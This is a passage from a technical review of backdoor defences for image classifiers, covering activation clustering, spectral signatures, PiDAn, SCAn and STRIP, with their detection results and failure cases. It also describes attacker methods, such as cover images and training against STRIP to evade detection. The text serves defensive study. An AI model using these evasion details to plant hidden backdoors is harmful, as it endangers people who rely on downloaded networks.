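Activation clustering examines each class separately, so it can work even if every class is a target. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues planted an all-to-all backdoor with 10% of each class poisoned, and clustering the activations separated 99.97% of the images correctly. Clustering the raw pixels separated only 58.6% correctly, so the separation comes from what the network has learned. Mixing poisoned images from three source classes made little difference.

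### Why the share of poisoned images matters

Activation clustering treats the smaller cluster as the poisoned one, so it works only if less than half of the class is poisoned. Having too few poisoned images is also a problem, as the mathematics of a related method shows.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each image in a class the score

s = ((h − h̄)·v)²

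Here h contains the image's features, h̄ is the average of h over the class, and v is the direction in which the class's features vary most. The method removes the images with the highest scores and retrains the network. The number of images removed is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects in a class.

This works if v points roughly from the clean images towards the poisoned ones. If a share ε of the class is poisoned and the averages of the two groups are a distance Δ apart, the gap adds ε(1 − ε)·Δ² to the variance in that direction. When Δ is eight times the natural standard deviation σ, poisoning 10% of the class adds 5.8σ², which is easy to notice. Poisoning 1% adds only 0.6σ², so v may follow some ordinary difference between the images instead.

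Tran and colleagues proved that the scores separate the groups reliably if

Δ² ≥ 6σ²/ε

A gap of 7.7σ is therefore sufficient when 10% of the images are poisoned, 11σ when 5% are and 24σ when 1% are. The method may also work with smaller gaps.

The researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10 with triggers shaped like a single pixel, an X or an L, in various colours and positions. Each trigger sent one source class to one target. They added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 images in the target class. In 18 tests with 500 poisoned images, the method missed at most seven of them. With 250, it usually missed none or one, but it missed 57 in the worst case. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was always within 1.5 percentage points of its rate on a clean network.

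The 57 missed images belonged to the weakest attack, which had a success rate of 74%. A network that has only partly learned a trigger probably separates poisoned images from clean ones less clearly. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 images are hard to separate when the trigger is a single pixel.

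*SCRUB-FL* (2026) still uses the method as one step in removing backdoors, but flags only images far along v in the positive direction. The sign of v is arbitrary, so poisoned images could just as well lie on the negative side. Squaring the score, as Tran and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

### PiDAn: five sizes and five positions

*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) is designed for cases where the features of clean and poisoned images overlap too much for ordinary clustering. It first finds the main directions in which a class's features vary, which mostly describe the clean images. It then weights the images to make the weighted sum of their features as large as possible outside those directions. Poisoned images tend to get different weights from clean ones, so the weights in a target class form two groups.

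PiDAn tests whether two bell curves fit a class's weights much better than one. It compares the result with the median over all classes to get an anomaly index, and flags the class if the index is above 3. The table shows the target class's index on traffic signs.

| Trigger size | Anomaly index | Trigger position | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | 13.0 | top left | 17.9 |
| 4×4 | 14.6 | top right | 14.1 |
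| 5×5 | 10.0 | bottom left | 14.3 |
| 6×6 | 11.5 | bottom right | 10.4 |
| 7×7 | 12.7 | middle | 13.1 |

All the values are far above the threshold, and the index doesn't consistently rise or fall with trigger size. The index also exceeded the threshold for two triggers that covered the whole image. Detection worked regardless of the number of source classes, even when the trigger worked on all 42 other signs.

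Reducing the number of poisoned images had a much larger effect. With 5% as many poisoned images as genuine ones, the index fell to about 2 and PiDAn missed the target class. The attack success rate also fell, to 80% on traffic signs and 65% on ImageNet photographs. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that attackers usually want higher rates, but a trigger that works on 80% of images is still dangerous.

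PiDAn could also be vulnerable to attacks with many target classes, as Neural Cleanse is, because it compares classes with one another. The comparison may not be necessary, though. In 13 two-class networks, the score before conversion ranged from 26 to 119 for clean classes and from 360 to 1,104 for target classes, so one fixed threshold would have separated them. A defender would still need to know where to set it for a new dataset.

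### Triggers that work only on some source classes

*Demon in the Variant* shows that attackers have to train deliberately for a backdoor that works only on some source classes. The paper added a trigger to 200 traffic sign images from a single class and relabelled them as the target class. The trigger then also worked on images of other classes, with an overall success rate of 55%.

To restrict the trigger to the source class, they added correctly labelled "cover images" from other classes, a technique that TrojAI's testers later used. When cover images made up 1% of the training data, the trigger worked on 98% of images from the source class and only 5% of the others. In a two-dimensional plot, the poisoned images now overlapped with clean images of the target class.

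The paper's detector, SCAn (Statistical Contamination Analyzer), describes an image's features as

r = μ + e

All images of one kind share the same μ, and e represents variation between them, such as lighting and viewing angle. SCAn assumes that e follows the same distribution in every class and learns that distribution from clean images. For each class, it then tests whether two values of μ explain the features significantly better than one.

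Knowing how much images naturally vary makes small differences between poisoned and clean images easier to detect. Suppose the two groups differ by 5 units in a direction where the natural standard deviation is 10, and by 3 units in a direction where it is 1. Ordinary clustering may focus on the first direction because the features vary most there, but the groups overlap. SCAn gives more weight to the second, where the groups are three standard deviations apart.

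The assumption about e is plausible for traffic signs, which are photographed in similar conditions. It is less plausible for animals and vehicles, because cats vary in pose in ways that trucks don't.

Wang, Li and colleagues compared three methods on traffic signs with cover images. The last two columns cover only images in the target class.

| Method | Target classes flagged | Clean classes flagged | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
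|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering (silhouette above 0.10) | 100% | 62% | 83% | 17% |
| SCAn | 97% | 5% | 33% | 52% |
| PiDAn | 97% | 6% | 98% | 13% |

SCAn identified the target class but not the poisoned images in it, so a defender would not know which images to delete. With 42 clean sign classes, both SCAn and PiDAn would also flag about two of them for each real target.

*Demon in the Variant* reports that activation clustering fails because of cover images, but other results cast doubt on this explanation. In the comparison by Wang, Li and colleagues, activation clustering flagged all target classes and about 60% of the clean ones even without cover images. Clustering worked almost perfectly on the all-to-all MNIST backdoor, although that backdoor also depended on the source class. The problem may instead be that the silhouette test is unreliable on harder datasets.

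The same comparison is unfair to spectral signatures because it limited the method to removing too few images. Each target class from ImageNet contained 800 genuine and 400 poisoned images, and the team removed the 15% with the highest scores, about 180 images. Tran and colleagues' own rule would have removed 600. Even with perfect scores, over half of the poisoned images would have remained. For one pair of classes, 174 of the removed images were poisoned, close to the maximum. For another pair, the method removed no poisoned images, which the low limit can't explain.

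### STRIP: blending incoming images

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks images while the network is in use. It blends each incoming image with a set of clean images, for example 100, and classifies the results. Blending a clean picture of a dog with other pictures usually makes the network's predictions uncertain. If the dog picture has a trigger that still works after blending, the network keeps predicting the target class with high confidence.

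STRIP calculates the entropy of the class probabilities for each blend and averages it:

H = (1/N) · Σ (−Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ)

N is the number of blends and yᵢ is the probability of class i. STRIP flags the image if H is below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold so that STRIP flags a small share of clean images, such as 1%.

The formula measures the network's confidence in each blend, but not whether the predicted class stays the same. If the network classified half of the blends as cats and the other half as ships, all with high confidence, H would still be close to zero.

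STRIP doesn't compare classes, so having many targets shouldn't affect it. Gao, Xu and colleagues planted ten triggers in a CIFAR-10 network, each targeting a different class. With a threshold that flagged 0.5% of clean images, STRIP missed at most 0.1% of the images carrying each trigger.

### Whether the trigger survives blending

Blending an incoming image with weight w reduces its trigger's opacity from m to w·m. With equal weights, an opaque trigger drops to an opacity of 0.5, and one with an opacity of 0.3 drops to 0.15. The network must still respond to the trigger at this reduced opacity. In the tests by Lin and colleagues described earlier, a network trained on an opaque square responded to only 46% of images when the square's opacity was 0.5.

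The trigger's position matters because the second image is blended over it. In MNIST, the corners are black in nearly every image, so a white square there still stands out after blending. In the middle, the second image's digit may cover it. A larger trigger has more pixels that can stay visible, but it is also more likely to overlap with the object.

STRIP worked well across different trigger sizes and opacities in the original tests. It made no errors when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole image at an opacity of 0.3. With a smaller trigger at opacities from 0.1 to 0.5, it missed at most 0.1% of the triggered images. The networks in these tests must have responded to weakened versions of their triggers.

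*Defense Against Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks* reports that STRIP missed 99.4% of the triggered images on the CIFAR-10 network with seven targets and movable 8×8 triggers. The paper gives this result alongside a plot for one target class. The number of targets is unlikely to explain the failure, since STRIP had handled ten. *Defense Against Multi-target Trojan Attacks*, the earlier version of the paper, argues that blending damages a trigger that lies over the main object.

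A follow-up test supports this explanation. The researchers used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions most important to a prediction, to choose which part of the image to blend. STRIP then missed 30% of poisoned images while flagging 1% of clean ones. Without Grad-CAM, it had flagged only 0.02% of clean images instead of the intended 1%, so its threshold was too strict and the 99.4% miss rate somewhat overstates the problem. Testing the same triggers in a fixed corner would have shown more directly how much position matters.

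Blending also removes features of the source class, so STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only when those features are present. *Demon in the Variant* tried to improve STRIP's detection by blending only with images from the correct source class, but STRIP still had to flag 54% of clean traffic signs to catch 95% of the triggered ones.

An attacker can also train against STRIP by adding randomly labeled blended images that contain the trigger. In Gao, Xu and colleagues' test, this made the entropies of clean and triggered images similar, while the trigger still worked 99.95% of the time. But it also raised the entropy of clean images to over 3 bits, close to the maximum of 3.3 for ten classes, which a defender could notice.

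### Results by trigger type in 2025

Pu, Song and Wang (2025), in *NCCR*, compared activation clustering and STRIP on ResNet-34 networks with four kinds of trigger. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Trigger | Clustering, CIFAR-10 | STRIP, CIFAR-10 | Clustering, GTSRB | STRIP, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Blended picture | 0.99 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Added signal (SIG) | 0.99 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
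| Reflection (ReFool) | 0.98 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

STRIP did much worse on triggers spread across the image. If half of the test images had triggers, flagging every image would give an F1 of 0.67, so STRIP's scores on added signals and reflections may be no better than that. Its result on the Hello Kitty picture was perfect, but the networks and triggers differed, so one success with a large, faint trigger doesn't show that STRIP can handle others.

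Activation clustering performed almost equally well on every type of trigger, which fits the idea that it needs only a difference in features between clean and poisoned images. But Pu and colleagues don't report how many images they poisoned, the factor most likely to weaken its performance. Their own detector measures how much the network's neurons change when strong noise destroys the image, then clusters the results. It scored above 0.998 on every trigger.

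### What the user of a downloaded network lacks

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SCAn and PiDAn all need the poisoned images, so running them on the user's own clean images won't reveal a backdoor. If the user asks for the training set, a dishonest supplier can delete the poisoned images first.

SCAn and PiDAn also need images known to be clean. On ImageNet photographs with cover images, PiDAn found 82% of target classes when its clean images amounted to 1% of the genuine training images, and 98% when they amounted to 10%.

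STRIP suits a downloaded network better, since it needs only class probabilities and some clean images, which don't have to be labelled. With ten blends per image, it added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6 milliseconds. But like other checks on incoming images, it can't show that a network is free of backdoors before it is used.

A user could also save incoming images and cluster them once enough contain the trigger. This may not work for natural backdoors. Tao and colleagues added images with natural triggers to sets of clean images and found that activation clustering couldn't distinguish the mixed sets from the clean ones. The network had learned these triggers from ordinary images, so it may process them much like genuine features of the target class.
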